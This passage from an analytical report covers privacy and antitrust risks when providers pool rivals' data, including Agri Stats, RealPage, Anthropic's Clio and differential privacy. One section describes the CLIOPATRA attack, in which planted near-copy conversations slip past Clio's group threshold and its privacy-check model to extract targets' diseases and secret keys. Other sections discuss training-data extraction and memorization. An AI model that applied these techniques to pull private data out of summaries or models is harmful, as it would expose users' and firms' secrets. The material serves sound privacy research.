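| 3 contributors, none above 70% | 20%, 70%, 10% | ±1.4 |
| 5 contributors, none above 50% | 45%, 50%, 5% | ±1.0 |
| 5 contributors, none above 25% | 25%, 25%, 50% | ±20 |

The cap on each firm's share matters more here than the minimum number of firms. Raising the minimum from three to five doesn't help if two large firms have 95% of the market and three small ones share the rest. With a 25% cap, the attacker and the target together can't supply more than half of the average, and the attacker's estimate of the target's figure is less accurate than its guess about the other firms. Many statistics offices test for this attack directly with the p-percent rule, under which they withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within p percent.

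Agri Stats gave its customers most of what they needed for the subtraction. In one weekly chicken report, the line for marinated drumsticks showed a processor its own sales volume and the industry's, so it could calculate that it had about 19% of the market. The line also showed the processor's average price, the industry's average price, and the processor's rank of seventh out of eight sellers. Some product categories had only two sellers, so each could calculate the other's price exactly.

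Comparing two averages, or differencing, can reveal one firm's data even when both averages satisfy every rule. If five firms have an average price of 100, and the average rises to 102 when a sixth joins, the sixth firm charges 6 × 102 − 5 × 100 = 112. If the firms are weighted equally, both averages would have met the old five-firm minimum and its 25% cap. To catch this attack, the provider has to compare each new statistic with those it has already released.

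The calculation assumes that the first five firms kept their prices the same. If each had raised its price by 1, the newcomer would be charging 107. Differencing therefore works best over short periods, or between two overlapping groups at the same moment, such as all hotels in a city and all except those near the airport. An AI assistant that answers free-form questions makes such comparisons easier because its users can choose the groups.

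The attacker also has to know who joined or left, and Agri Stats used to list the participants in its reports. When Seaboard, a pork processor, left the pork reports for a while in 2017, a finance executive at its rival Smithfield wrote to ask Agri Stats when it would be back. An employee replied that Seaboard would not be in the January report. Smithfield therefore knew that this report would lack Seaboard's data, though nothing in the exchange shows that Smithfield was differencing. The settlement's ban on participant lists and contributor counts makes the attack harder.

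Differencing can also recover a figure the provider has suppressed. In an example from Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a report on 100 conversations lists 70% as "low" frustration and 29% as "medium". The report omits the "high" category, but the remaining conversation must belong to it. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, a small group or an organization.

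If the two smaller firms in the first example collude by sharing their prices, they can calculate (96 − 18 − 8) / 0.7 = 100, the leader's exact price. Larger minimums help, but if two of five contributors collude, each of the others is hidden among only three firms. The colluders may simply have the same owner or adviser. Individual Agri Stats employees often advised several competing processors at once.

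### What meat processors did with the reports

Agri Stats' customers worked hard to identify one another, according to the government's complaint in the Federal Register. Many reports had a separate line for each plant, identified by number instead of name. An insider could recognize a plant from an unusual feature of its operations or products. Agri Stats also often gave figures to four decimal places, so anyone who had identified a plant on one page could search other reports for the same figure and gather the rest of the plant's data. Tyson's director of competitive intelligence testified that he did this.

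Some companies routinely identified their rivals in the data. Staff from several Tyson departments met regularly to work out which pork plant was which. An employee of Mountaire, a chicken company, considered identifying rivals part of her official duties. A Butterball employee boasted of being able to pick out turkey companies "with 100% certainty". In December 2015, Cargill had a spreadsheet tracking the prices of four named turkey rivals. The complaint alleges that Agri Stats knew about this and did nothing to stop it.

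Most of this evidence concerns figures for single plants or companies with the names removed. It shows that removing names gave little protection, but not that a threshold of five would have failed. It also suggests that a provider should assume its customers will combine everything it publishes.

Agri Stats employees also sometimes disclosed information that the reports omitted. In 2016 an account manager told Cargill that the HEB grocery chain paid 24 cents more for one of Cargill's ground turkey products than for the other supplier's. Cargill knew its own price, so it could work out its rival's. An AI assistant with access to every customer's raw data could disclose the same kind of information in a chat. To prevent this, the provider would have to apply the threshold to the assistant's answers as well as to published reports.

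The government's evidence on prices points to a problem that better anonymity would not solve. According to the US Department of Justice, processors did the most harm with the sales reports, which mostly compared their prices with averages for very similar products. Marc Rysman, the plaintiffs' economic expert, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price the reports showed as low as to cut one shown as high. In a competitive market, he would expect the two to be about equally likely.

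Rysman also found that when the reports stopped, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%, after he accounted for other influences. Bacon prices rose by over 20% after Agri Stats began reporting on bacon and fell by about 8.6% after it stopped.

The case settled before trial, so no court has tested these estimates. Agri Stats paused its pork and turkey reports in late 2019 because of private antitrust suits, which may also have made the processors more cautious about raising prices. The pandemic disrupted meat markets shortly afterward, making the reports' effect harder to isolate. The bacon result is more persuasive because prices moved in the expected direction both when reporting began and when it ended.

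Agri Stats denied the allegations and defended its reports as benchmarks that help processors become more efficient. It admitted nothing in the settlement. The Department accepts that sharing production data can help less efficient firms catch up, but argues that the sharing also weakens the incentive to innovate, because rivals can quickly copy any improvement.

If Rysman is right, no threshold fully solves the problem. Suppose Birch learns that it charges €12 less than the average of its five rivals. It can raise its price with little fear of losing guests, even if it doesn't know what any one rival charges.

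### Applying a threshold to text

AI companies also use thresholds when they summarize what their users talk about, as Anthropic does with Clio. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains that before conversations are grouped, a model summarizes each one, with instructions to leave out private details. Each group must then include enough conversations and enough separate accounts. The model that writes the group descriptions has the same instructions, and a final check by a model removes any description that still seems to contain private details.

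Tamkin and colleagues say that k-anonymity and differential privacy are hard to apply to such rich text, so they measured the results instead. They ran Clio on 5,000 conversations and had a model check each stage for information that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organization. It found such information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. These results suggest that Clio rarely leaks by accident, but the test did not include deliberate attempts to make it leak.

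Clio has a threshold but no real equivalent of a dominance cap. A provider can calculate one firm's share of an average, but there is no obvious way to measure one conversation's share of a two-sentence description. A description of fifty conversations could therefore come almost entirely from one of them.

Quoting a single example in a group's summary can expose someone's private data, as *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) shows. Mehta planted canaries, such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in 60% of 3,000 synthetic conversations, sorted the conversations into groups, and summarized each group by quoting examples from it. The summaries revealed only 51 of the 1,835 canaries, but those 51 were spread across 50 of the 52 groups that contained any.

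Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per group and removed text that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or canary. No canaries leaked, and the number of published summaries fell from 54 to 32. He didn't test the two safeguards separately, but his figures suggest that the threshold did little to prevent leaks. All 32 remaining groups contained canaries, and in the first test only two groups with canaries had not leaked. If the remaining groups were the same as before, at least 30 of them had leaked in the first test, so removing the suspicious text must have stopped those leaks. This was an easy test for that safeguard because the software was set up to recognise canaries, whereas Cedar's planned price of €165 looks like any other price.

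### Fake contributors

In CLIOPATRA, the attack on Clio by Annamalai and colleagues, the attacker submits near-copies of the target's conversation to get past the threshold. The attacker can also use the threshold to detect whether the target's conversation is in the group. If the minimum is 50 conversations, the attacker submits exactly 49 near-copies. Clio then publishes a description only if the target's conversation joins them, so a published description is a sign that the group includes the target.

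The 65% success rate came from a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen, a family of open-weight models. A copy that used Anthropic's Claude models, for which Anthropic had written Clio's instructions, protected the targets better. Against that copy, the attacker could confidently name the disease of 17% of the targets and was always right. When the attacker also guessed in the other cases, the best version of the attack got 39% right. An attacker who never saw Clio's output and guessed from the target's age, gender and one symptom got 22% right.

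These tests mixed each target with 1,000 real conversations, far fewer than Clio normally handles. Larger datasets gave more protection. An attacker who knew five symptoms could extract the disease with confidence for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

Clio's final check did not stop the attack. Across all the models tested, 163 descriptions revealed a target's disease, and the checking model flagged none of them. It gave more than half the best privacy rating, partly because they contained no names, although an attacker who already knows whose conversation is in the group does not need a name.

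In an experiment closer to a business secret, Annamalai and colleagues wrote 100 conversations in which a company asks for an app and supplies a secret access key. An attacker who knew the company's name and the type of app recovered the key in 56 cases. The conversations told the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the summary more likely to include it, so the result may overstate the risk to an ordinary contract.

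When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on the attack's feasibility, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that three outside research groups had each used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic published the combined results.

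Before publication, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results. The team could not identify anyone, though it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group.

The Imperial team worked only from the published results and did not plant conversations. Anthropic considers planting possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. An attacker would not know a study's dates in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be selected in random sampling, form a group of their own and get past human reviewers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know a study's design beforehand, and that malicious users already send AI services large numbers of automated conversations.

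Random sampling is the strongest of Anthropic's arguments. Suppose a study uses 1% of all conversations. To get about 49 copies into the sample, the attacker has to submit about 4,900, which is feasible with automation. But the target's conversation has only a 1% chance of being in the sample, however many copies the attacker sends. This makes an attack on one chosen conversation unattractive, though someone who discusses the same secret every day is more likely to have at least one of those conversations sampled. Anthropic also left business customers out of these studies. A pricing assistant that summarizes all six chains' data every week would have neither protection.

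Raising the minimum means the attacker needs more accounts, such as 999 for a minimum of 1,000, but the attack works the same way. The attacker doesn't have to know the exact minimum. When Annamalai and colleagues submitted 1,000 copies against a minimum of 50, the copies still landed in the target's group about as often. Clio would then write its description from a random 50 of the 1,001 conversations, so it would include the target's conversation about 5% of the time.

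A head count protects people only if each contributor is a separate person or firm. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Clio's thresholds require each finding to represent a "meaningful diversity of users". Fifty accounts run by one person would pass a count of accounts without providing any diversity. Numerical averages have the same weakness. If Birch registered four invented hotel chains and entered their prices itself, an average across those four chains, Birch and Cedar would have six contributors, but Birch would know five of the prices and could calculate Cedar's exactly.

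Providers can make it much harder to invent contributors by checking who their customers are. Agri Stats took data directly from processors' accounting systems, sent specialists to set up each new site and audited the figures, so inventing a meat company would have been impractical. A provider with six hotel chains under contract can check them in a similar way, as long as it treats companies with the same owner as one contributor. The provider of a free chatbot with millions of users can't check them as easily.

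### Why a threshold cannot work inside the weights

To enforce a threshold, a provider has to count the contributors to each output and withhold the output if there are too few. It can count the firms in an average or the accounts in the group that a Clio description covers. It can't count the contributors to a trained model's output, because the model's weights don't record whose data changed them.

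Counting the firms in the training data doesn't show how many contributed to a particular detail in an answer. If a provider fine-tunes a model on all six chains' contracts, every answer counts as having six contributors, even a draft agreement that contains Cedar's €98 price. But the model learned that price only from Cedar's data, so the price has one contributor. The cancellation clause in the same draft may reflect all six chains' contracts, and nothing in the text shows the difference.

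In principle, the provider could find out by training six more models, each without one chain's data, and checking whether the answer changes. If leaving out Cedar removes the €98, the answer depended on Cedar. But the provider would have to run all six models alongside the original and retrain them after every update. Other methods estimate how much each training example influenced an answer with less computation, but they are approximate, so they can't guarantee that a minimum number of chains contributed.

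A provider can instead apply the threshold before training. It could replace the six chains' contract prices with averages that have at least five contributors, none above 25%, and train the model only on those. That would keep Cedar's €98 out of the weights. But the model would contain much less information about individual contracts, and rivals could still use subtraction and differencing on any averages they extracted. If one version of the model was trained on an average for five chains and the next on an average for six, a customer who got both averages could calculate the sixth chain's price.

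## How old data must be before rivals may share it

The withdrawn US safety zone for price surveys required data to be more than three months old and to come from a minimum number of contributors. The age requirement assumes that a secret becomes less useful to a rival as it ages. If Birch learns this week that Cedar plans to cut its trade-fair rate from €190 to €165, Birch can use that information to undercut Cedar, but only until the fair is over.

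Delay also makes it harder for competitors to keep prices high together. Suppose all six chains charge €190 and Cedar cuts its price to €165. If the other five see the cut the next morning and match it, Cedar gains one day of extra bookings and then earns €25 less per room, so it probably wouldn't cut its price. If they can't see the cut for 45 days, it may well be profitable. In its filing on Agri Stats, the US Department of Justice argues that companies may never cut prices if they expect rivals to notice and respond, and that colluding companies can use shared data to catch a member who cheats.

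### Three months, 45 days or a year

US authorities have set very different limits. The longest applies to RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords.

| Rule | Minimum age | Data covered |
|---|---|---|
| Safety zone for surveys, withdrawn in 2023 | More than 3 months | Prices and wages in a survey |
| Agri Stats settlement | 45 days on average | Every statistic in a report |
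| Agri Stats settlement | 90 days from the decision | Data that reflect production decisions |
| RealPage settlement | 12 months, and not from an active lease | Other landlords' confidential data used to train pricing models |

The 45-day limit is an average, so some of the data can be newer. Agri Stats must wait until the first day of the second month after the month the data cover, so February's data can appear on 1 April. Data from 1 February are then 59 days old and data from 28 February are 32 days old, which averages 45.5 days. Agri Stats' monthly reports already used data that were usually 30 to 60 days old, so the limit hardly changes them. It mainly rules out the weekly reports, whose data were 6 to 13 days old.

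Data about a production decision can still reveal future supply after 90 days. A pig reaches slaughter roughly ten months after its mother was bred, so a count of sows bred 90 days ago can be used to forecast pork supply about seven months ahead. The settlement has to rely on its other limits, such as the ban on most site-level figures, to address this.

The Department doesn't claim that any age is safe in general. It points out that information several months old may still be current if contracts renew only every six or twelve months. Cedar's contract with the airline is like that, so a ten-month-old copy still gives the right price if the contract has two months to run.

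### How quickly an occupancy figure loses its value

A simple model shows how much a delay protects. Let ρ be the correlation between Cedar's occupancy in one month and the next, where 1 means that one month predicts the next perfectly and 0 means that it doesn't help at all. Suppose also that each month depends on the past only through the month before. The correlation between two months that are k months apart is then ρᵏ, and the share of today's variation that the older figure explains is the square of that:

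share explained = ρ²ᵏ

If the monthly correlation ρ is 0.9, a figure 12 months old explains 0.9²⁴, or about 8%, of the variation in today's figure. If ρ is 0.98, it explains about 62%. These two correlations are easy to confuse in a small sample, but they lead to opposite conclusions about a 12-month rule.

Under the same model, if Birch's estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points without any of Cedar's data, an old figure from Cedar reduces that error to 10 × √(1 − ρ²ᵏ) percentage points.

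| Age of the figure | Share explained, ρ = 0.9 | Birch's error | Share explained, ρ = 0.98 | Birch's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 73% | 5.2 points | 94% | 2.4 points |
| 3 months | 53% | 6.8 points | 89% | 3.4 points |
| 12 months | 8% | 9.6 points | 62% | 6.2 points |
| 16 months | 3% | 9.8 points | 52% | 6.9 points |

After a 12-month delay, the shared data barely reduces Birch's error in the faster-changing market, but it still removes more than a third of that error in the slower one. To keep the share explained below s, a provider must wait at least ln s / (2 ln ρ) months. In the slower market, keeping it below 8% takes more than five years.

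Because hotel demand is seasonal, the model overstates how well a 12-month rule protects hotels. Data from last year's trade-fair week is probably a better guide to this year's fair week than data from an ordinary week last month, and a 12-month rule releases the fair data just as the next fair comes around. An 18-month rule would hold it back until this year's fair was over.

Old figures also reveal more as they accumulate. Suppose Cedar's occupancy fluctuates by about 8 points around a level that rarely changes. Birch can estimate that level to within about 8 points from one old month, and to within 8 / √36 = 1.3 points from the average of 36 old months, if the fluctuations are independent. Birch still wouldn't know how this month differs from the usual level, but it would know that Cedar normally fills more of its rooms than Birch does, and by how much.

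### Secrets that keep their value

Tonight's room price is already public and loses nearly all its value by tomorrow. Cedar's €98 crew rate stays current until the contract ends in June, and after that Birch could still use it to estimate roughly where the next negotiation will start. Cedar's room-cleaning costs and loan repayments may change little for years, and a rival could use them to work out how long Cedar would survive a price war. Personal details can stay sensitive even longer. A guest's date of birth never changes, and a medical condition mentioned in a booking may be just as private ten years later.

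A pricing formula also lasts until somebody changes it, and a rival can reconstruct it from data that look harmless. For example, Cedar's records from two years ago might show that it kept its rate at €190 if it had sold 75% of its rooms two weeks before a fair, and otherwise cut the rate to €165. Birch can combine that rule with something it can see today, such as how many rooms Cedar's website still offers, to predict whether Cedar will cut its rate next week.

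A document's age can also be hard to determine. A plan written 14 months ago to open a hotel next spring would pass a check of the file's date, even though the hotel hasn't opened yet. An email from yesterday may quote a contract that expired in 2022. A table of bookings has a date on every row, but the letters and contracts that staff give an AI assistant mix old facts with current ones. A provider could try to date each fact separately, but it might miss some.

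### How RealPage used landlords' data

RealPage is the largest US provider of commercial software for setting apartment rents. The US government and a group of states sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. The plaintiffs alleged that competing landlords had unlawfully agreed to share confidential data through the software and to let it align their prices. They also accused RealPage of using its store of landlords' data to monopolize the market for such software.

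Two of RealPage's products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, drew on confidential data from the programs that landlords use to run their buildings. According to the US Department of Justice, these data included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy projections. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, reports that RealPage received updates every night. A third product, Lease Rent Options, used figures that landlords entered, which sometimes included confidential information about competitors.

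RealPage used the data both to train its models and to run its software. It trained three models for AI Revenue Management. AI Demand predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment. AI Supply I and AI Supply II predict whether a current tenant will renew a lease, the first before the landlord has approved a new rent and the second after. At runtime, the software combined these predictions with other data, including competitors' data, to recommend a rent.

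Competitors' data also set a floor and a ceiling for the recommendations. According to the complaint, RealPage let its recommendations go above the ceiling but not below the floor, which tended to push rents up. The government also quotes RealPage and landlords saying that a rising tide raises all ships to explain how the software would affect prices.

### What the RealPage settlement allows

RealPage and the federal government settled on 24 November 2025. According to Common Dreams, RealPage emphasized that it paid no penalty and admitted no guilt. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) gave the company 180 days from the court's initial order to change how it used data.

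At runtime, RealPage generally may not use one landlord's confidential data to recommend a rent to another, however old the data are. The US Department of Justice describes two exceptions:

- A building with less than two years of its own records may borrow data from another owner's building if its own landlord has no comparable building to borrow from. The other building must be in a different metropolitan area, and RealPage may not use the same borrowed data for competing owners in one area.
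- RealPage may make limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024, when it collected figures from landlords by phone, email and similar means. It may not run new surveys for its pricing software.

The rules for training are looser. RealPage may train its models on other landlords' confidential data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from an active lease. The second condition excludes, for example, a 14-month lease signed 13 months ago, which is old enough but still sets the rent the tenant pays today. The Department notes that 12 months is the most common lease length and that only about 7% of leases run longer. The judgment therefore treats leases in a copy of the database as inactive once the copy is at least 16 months old. This leaves a small gap, because RealPage could then train on a two-year lease signed just before the copy was made, even though the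 lease would still have eight months to run.

The age of the data is only one of the limits on training. RealPage may use competitors' rents only to train AI Supply II, not to calculate a market rent or a building's rank in the market. Its three existing models may learn differences between states but nothing more local, and any other model trained on competitors' data may not learn any geographic differences within the country. The Department considers harm from the state-level exception unlikely, partly because states tend to be larger than the largest local market in the complaint. But the judgment counts the District of Columbia as a state, so a "statewide" effect there would describe only part of Washington's rental market, which extends well beyond the District.

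RealPage also has to retrain any model trained on data that these rules prohibit. Deleting the old records from its database would not have been enough, because the models had already learned from them. Retraining is likely to be much cheaper for software that predicts renewals than for a large language model.

The judgment is strictest about disclosure. Apart from the exception for old surveys, RealPage may not use its pricing software to give a landlord any competitor's confidential data, "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age". The 12-month rule lets RealPage train its models on old leases, but the company still may not show those leases to competing landlords.

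The government can have the court appoint a monitor of its choice, whom RealPage may not oppose and must pay. The monitor serves for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months, and may interview employees and inspect the software's code, how RealPage trains its models, and which data the models use at runtime. These inspections are useful because a landlord who sees only a recommended rent cannot tell how old the data behind it are. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. Even with the longest extension, the monitor could leave more than two years before the judgment expires, and the government would then have to rely on its own power to inspect the company for the remaining time.

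### Critics and court approval

The American Antitrust Institute worried that the runtime ban was ambiguous. The judgment defines a "Subject Property" as one for which the software recommends prices, and an "Unaffiliated Property" as one with a different owner. If "Subject Property" means the single building being priced, every other landlord's building is unaffiliated, and the software can't use its confidential data. If it means all the buildings that use the software, only buildings whose owners aren't RealPage customers are unaffiliated, and RealPage could keep using every customer's current data to advise the others.

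The Institute itself thought the wording elsewhere favored the stricter reading, and the government's explanation clearly supports it. The judgment also lets the court enforce a provision that isn't "clear and unambiguous on its face", as long as it is reasonably specific once the court interprets it in light of its purpose. RealPage would therefore have trouble defending the looser reading, although clearer definitions would have avoided the argument.

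A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the runtime ban does not cover data about competitors that a landlord enters itself. The Institute warned that in a city with only a few large landlords, one of them could collect the others' lease projections and enter them into the software. RealPage may not pass such data to another owner, and the judgment forbids training models on it, although the Institute believed the exception allowed training. The landlords might also break the law simply by exchanging the data. But the software could still base one landlord's recommended rent on fresh, confidential data about its rivals, which the ban was supposed to prevent.

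The Institute also doubted that the limits on training would achieve much, because RealPage can add unlimited recent local data if the data are public. The Census Bureau publishes vacancy rates and Zillow publishes monthly rents. A model can learn from year-old leases how tenants respond to a rent increase, then apply that to this month's public rents, much as Birch used Cedar's old pricing rule. Tenants' behavior probably changes more slowly than rents do, so a 12-month delay may remove little of what RealPage wants from the data. But how tenants across a whole state respond to rent increases reveals much less about one competitor than its current rents do.

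If the delay does make the software worse, it may hurt renters too. The Institute cites research in which, when demand was weak, rents fell faster in places where more landlords used pricing algorithms. A model that can't learn from recent local leases might be slower to detect a drop in demand.

An age rule also doesn't stop competitors from following the same pricing advice. In the Institute's example, RealPage recommends a 20% increase to every landlord in a city without using any confidential data. Each landlord expects the others to have received similar advice, so all of them can safely raise rents by 10%. Common Dreams reported a similar objection from Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an antitrust advocacy group, who called the settlement a sham because price fixing with public data is still price fixing. The judgment partly addresses this problem by barring RealPage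 from rewarding landlords for accepting its recommendations and requiring it to let prices fall below the floor by as much as they can rise above the ceiling. Whether these terms are enough will depend on how landlords use the software.

The government received eight public comments on the judgment and stood by it, according to the Department of Justice's *Response to Public Comments* (2026). It told the court that the settlement fully resolved the problem, Perlman (2026) reported in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*. A federal judge in North Carolina then approved the settlement, according to Dixon (2026) in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) dates the approval to no later than 18 May, though its summary calls the approval preliminary. It also describes the settlement as including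 the plaintiff states. Rico (2025) reported that ten states had stayed out of the federal settlement in November. In a separate class action, a federal court approved nearly $360 million for renters, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

A later settlement in the same case suggests that 12 months was a compromise rather than a general standard. Willow Bridge, a Dallas property manager and one of the companies added to the suit, has its own pricing software. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), filed in July, would bar Willow Bridge from training that software on outside landlords' confidential data of any age, or from pooling rents and occupancy from its clients' buildings if they have different owners. But it exempts any product that meets the RealPage terms, so Willow Bridge could still use a model trained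 on competitors' year-old leases.

### What training does to old records

Applying RealPage's 12-month rule to the hotels' assistant would raise a different problem, because the rule counts the time since something happened, while a model's ability to reproduce a record depends partly on when the record appeared in training. If a provider fine-tuned the assistant today on a contract from 2023, the contract would be old but among the last things the model learned.

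Models can forget some of what they learned earlier. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues tested this in image, speech and language models in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022). They counted an example as forgotten if, after k further training steps without it, a particular privacy attack succeeded no more often than a chosen rate. Their attacks included membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data. The attacks became less successful as training continued on other data, although models forgot repeated examples more slowly.

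Jagielski and colleagues suggested that randomness in training causes some of this forgetting, and showed that models trained without it may not forget. They concluded that examples seen early in a very long training run may gain some privacy, while those seen later remain more exposed. A contract used for fine-tuning would be among the later examples.

Later results make forgetting look less reliable. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues trained models on data in a known order and found that a passage's position in that order had little effect on whether the model memorized it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier study, because attacks can become less successful on average while some passages are still memorized at the end of training. Passages that recur in the data also have no single position in the order.

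Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025) that a model sometimes can't reproduce a personal detail soon after training on it, but can after later training on similar-looking details. These delayed cases made up as much as a third of the memorization they found. If the same is true of business contracts, training on new contracts from Elm and Fir could make Cedar's old one easier to extract.

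A provider that follows an age rule may also keep refreshing what its model has memorized from old records. Suppose it builds a new version of the assistant every month by fine-tuning the same base model on everything more than 12 months old. Cedar's contract first qualifies in the thirteenth month and is then in the training data for every later version. After another year, the provider has trained a dozen models on the contract, with no gap in which it could be forgotten. A rival who can query several versions has several chances to extract it, as More and colleagues found with Pythia's checkpoints.

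Ordinary training doesn't make old records harder to copy word for word. Cedar's €98 price is as hard to predict in a three-year-old contract as in a new one, so the model is as likely to memorize it, and an extraction attack works the same way. The age rule only makes it more likely that the price is out of date when Birch gets it. Birch may not be able to tell if the price is old, since the model could reproduce it without the date. The delay may make no difference for a guest's medical condition or a clause that Cedar uses in every contract.

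The 12-month rule makes more sense for RealPage's models than for a language model. RealPage's models predict whether somebody will apply for an apartment or renew a lease, and a landlord sees a recommended rent. A competitor might learn something from many such recommendations, but the software isn't designed to reproduce another landlord's lease. A language model produces text, so it could reproduce a whole contract from its training data. If the provider of the hotels' assistant adopted RealPage's terms, it would keep Cedar's documents out of Elm's answers at runtime, then train the assistant on the same documents a year later. The terms would also ban the provider from disclosing those documents, however old they were, so it would need another safeguard to comply.

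## Differential privacy and the problem of protecting a whole firm

A provider that wants to train its assistant on Cedar's contracts without disclosing them can use differential privacy (DP), which adds random noise to limit how much those contracts change the model. How well this protects Cedar depends mostly on whether the limit applies to one record, one stretch of text or everything from one firm.

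### What epsilon means

Suppose M is a randomized procedure, such as training a model, and D and D′ are two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks one unit of data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ eᵋ × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy and more noise. The second number, δ (delta), is an allowance for rare results that break the limit. Researchers usually set it well below 1/n for a dataset of n people, according to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026). A larger δ would be dangerous because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n.

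Epsilon limits how much a result can change a rival's odds. Suppose Birch thinks there is an even chance that the provider trained on Cedar's contract, and then studies the finished model. By Bayes' rule, Birch multiplies its odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition. When δ is zero, that ratio can't exceed eᵋ. At ε = 1, odds of 1 to 1 become at most about 2.72 to 1, a probability of about 73%.

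| ε | Odds multiply by at most | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 45% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks may achieve much less. At ε = 8 the limit is too high to rule out much, so a provider has to rely on evidence that actual attacks fail.

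The same limit applies to extracting text. Suppose the contract counts as one unit, and a model that never saw it would put €98 in a draft crew agreement 3% of the time. Training on the contract at ε = 2 can raise that to at most 7.39 × 3%, or about 22%, plus δ.

Trying again doesn't get around the limit. If a thousand attempts to reproduce a long clause would together have one chance in a million of succeeding without the contract, they have at most 7.4 chances in a million with it, again plus δ. This is because anything computed from a private result, without going back to the data, is just as private. Knop and Liu (2025) explain this property, called post-processing, in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*. Refusal training lacks this property, which is why patient attackers could overcome it by retrying.

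Using the data again does weaken the guarantee. Under a second property, composition, the epsilons of separate computations on the same data add up. If a provider trains a new version of the assistant on Cedar's contracts every month at ε = 1, the total after a year is 12. More careful accounting can lower that total somewhat.

The differential privacy guarantee holds whatever else is in the dataset and whatever the attacker already knows. Fir can hand Birch all its records, and Birch can plant poisoned examples like those of Furukawa and Oprea, without raising the limit on what the model reveals about Cedar. But the guarantee covers only data that pass through the noisy computation. If software pastes Cedar's contract into the context window, a model trained with differential privacy can still repeat it in its output.

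### How private training works

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. In ordinary training, the algorithm takes a batch of records and computes a gradient for each, which is a list of numbers showing how to change every weight to reduce the penalty on that record. It averages the gradients and adjusts the weights accordingly. DP-SGD changes this in four ways:

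1. **Sampling.** The algorithm includes each record in a batch at random, with a small fixed probability, so an attacker can't know which steps used a given record.
2. **Clipping.** It computes each record's gradient separately and shrinks any that is longer than a limit C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. **Noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients, adds a random number with standard deviation σC to each entry, and divides by the batch size B.
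4. **Accounting.** A separate program calculates the total ε from σ, the sampling probability and the number of steps. Training has to stop before the total exceeds the provider's limit.

In symbols, the change at each step is proportional to

(1/B) × [clip(g₁) + clip(g₂) + … + N(0, σ²C²)]

where each g is one record's gradient and N is the noise. An unpredictable number such as Cedar's €98 tends to produce a large gradient. Clipping limits its effect, and the noise then makes it hard to tell whether the number was there at all. A cancellation clause that hundreds of contracts share survives better, because their gradients add up while the noise tends to cancel out over many steps.

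*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that DP-SGD takes much more memory and time than ordinary training because it computes a separate gradient for every record. It also notes that DP-SGD protects the weights even from someone who has a copy of them, whereas a deployed model shows its users only answers. A provider that never releases its weights therefore uses extra memory and time for more protection than it needs against Birch.

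The sampling step is easy to get wrong. Many researchers shuffle the data and process it in order, but calculate ε as if they had sampled at random, which can make a model look more private than it is. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) used this shortcut to save time in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, but warned others not to use it when reporting guarantees for sensitive data. Planting canaries can help reveal such errors, and Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a software library with tools for this.

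### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, trained with DP from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), describes a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, which Google had also used for an earlier model, Gemma 2. The team split it into sequences of 1,024 tokens and guaranteed an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each, so a typical sequence appeared in about four steps.

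To test VaultGemma for memorization, the team gave it 50 tokens from each of roughly a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even when the team accepted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorized a detectable amount.

VaultGemma is much less capable than an ordinary model of its size, as these scores from the report show.

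| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without DP | GPT-2 1.5B, without DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

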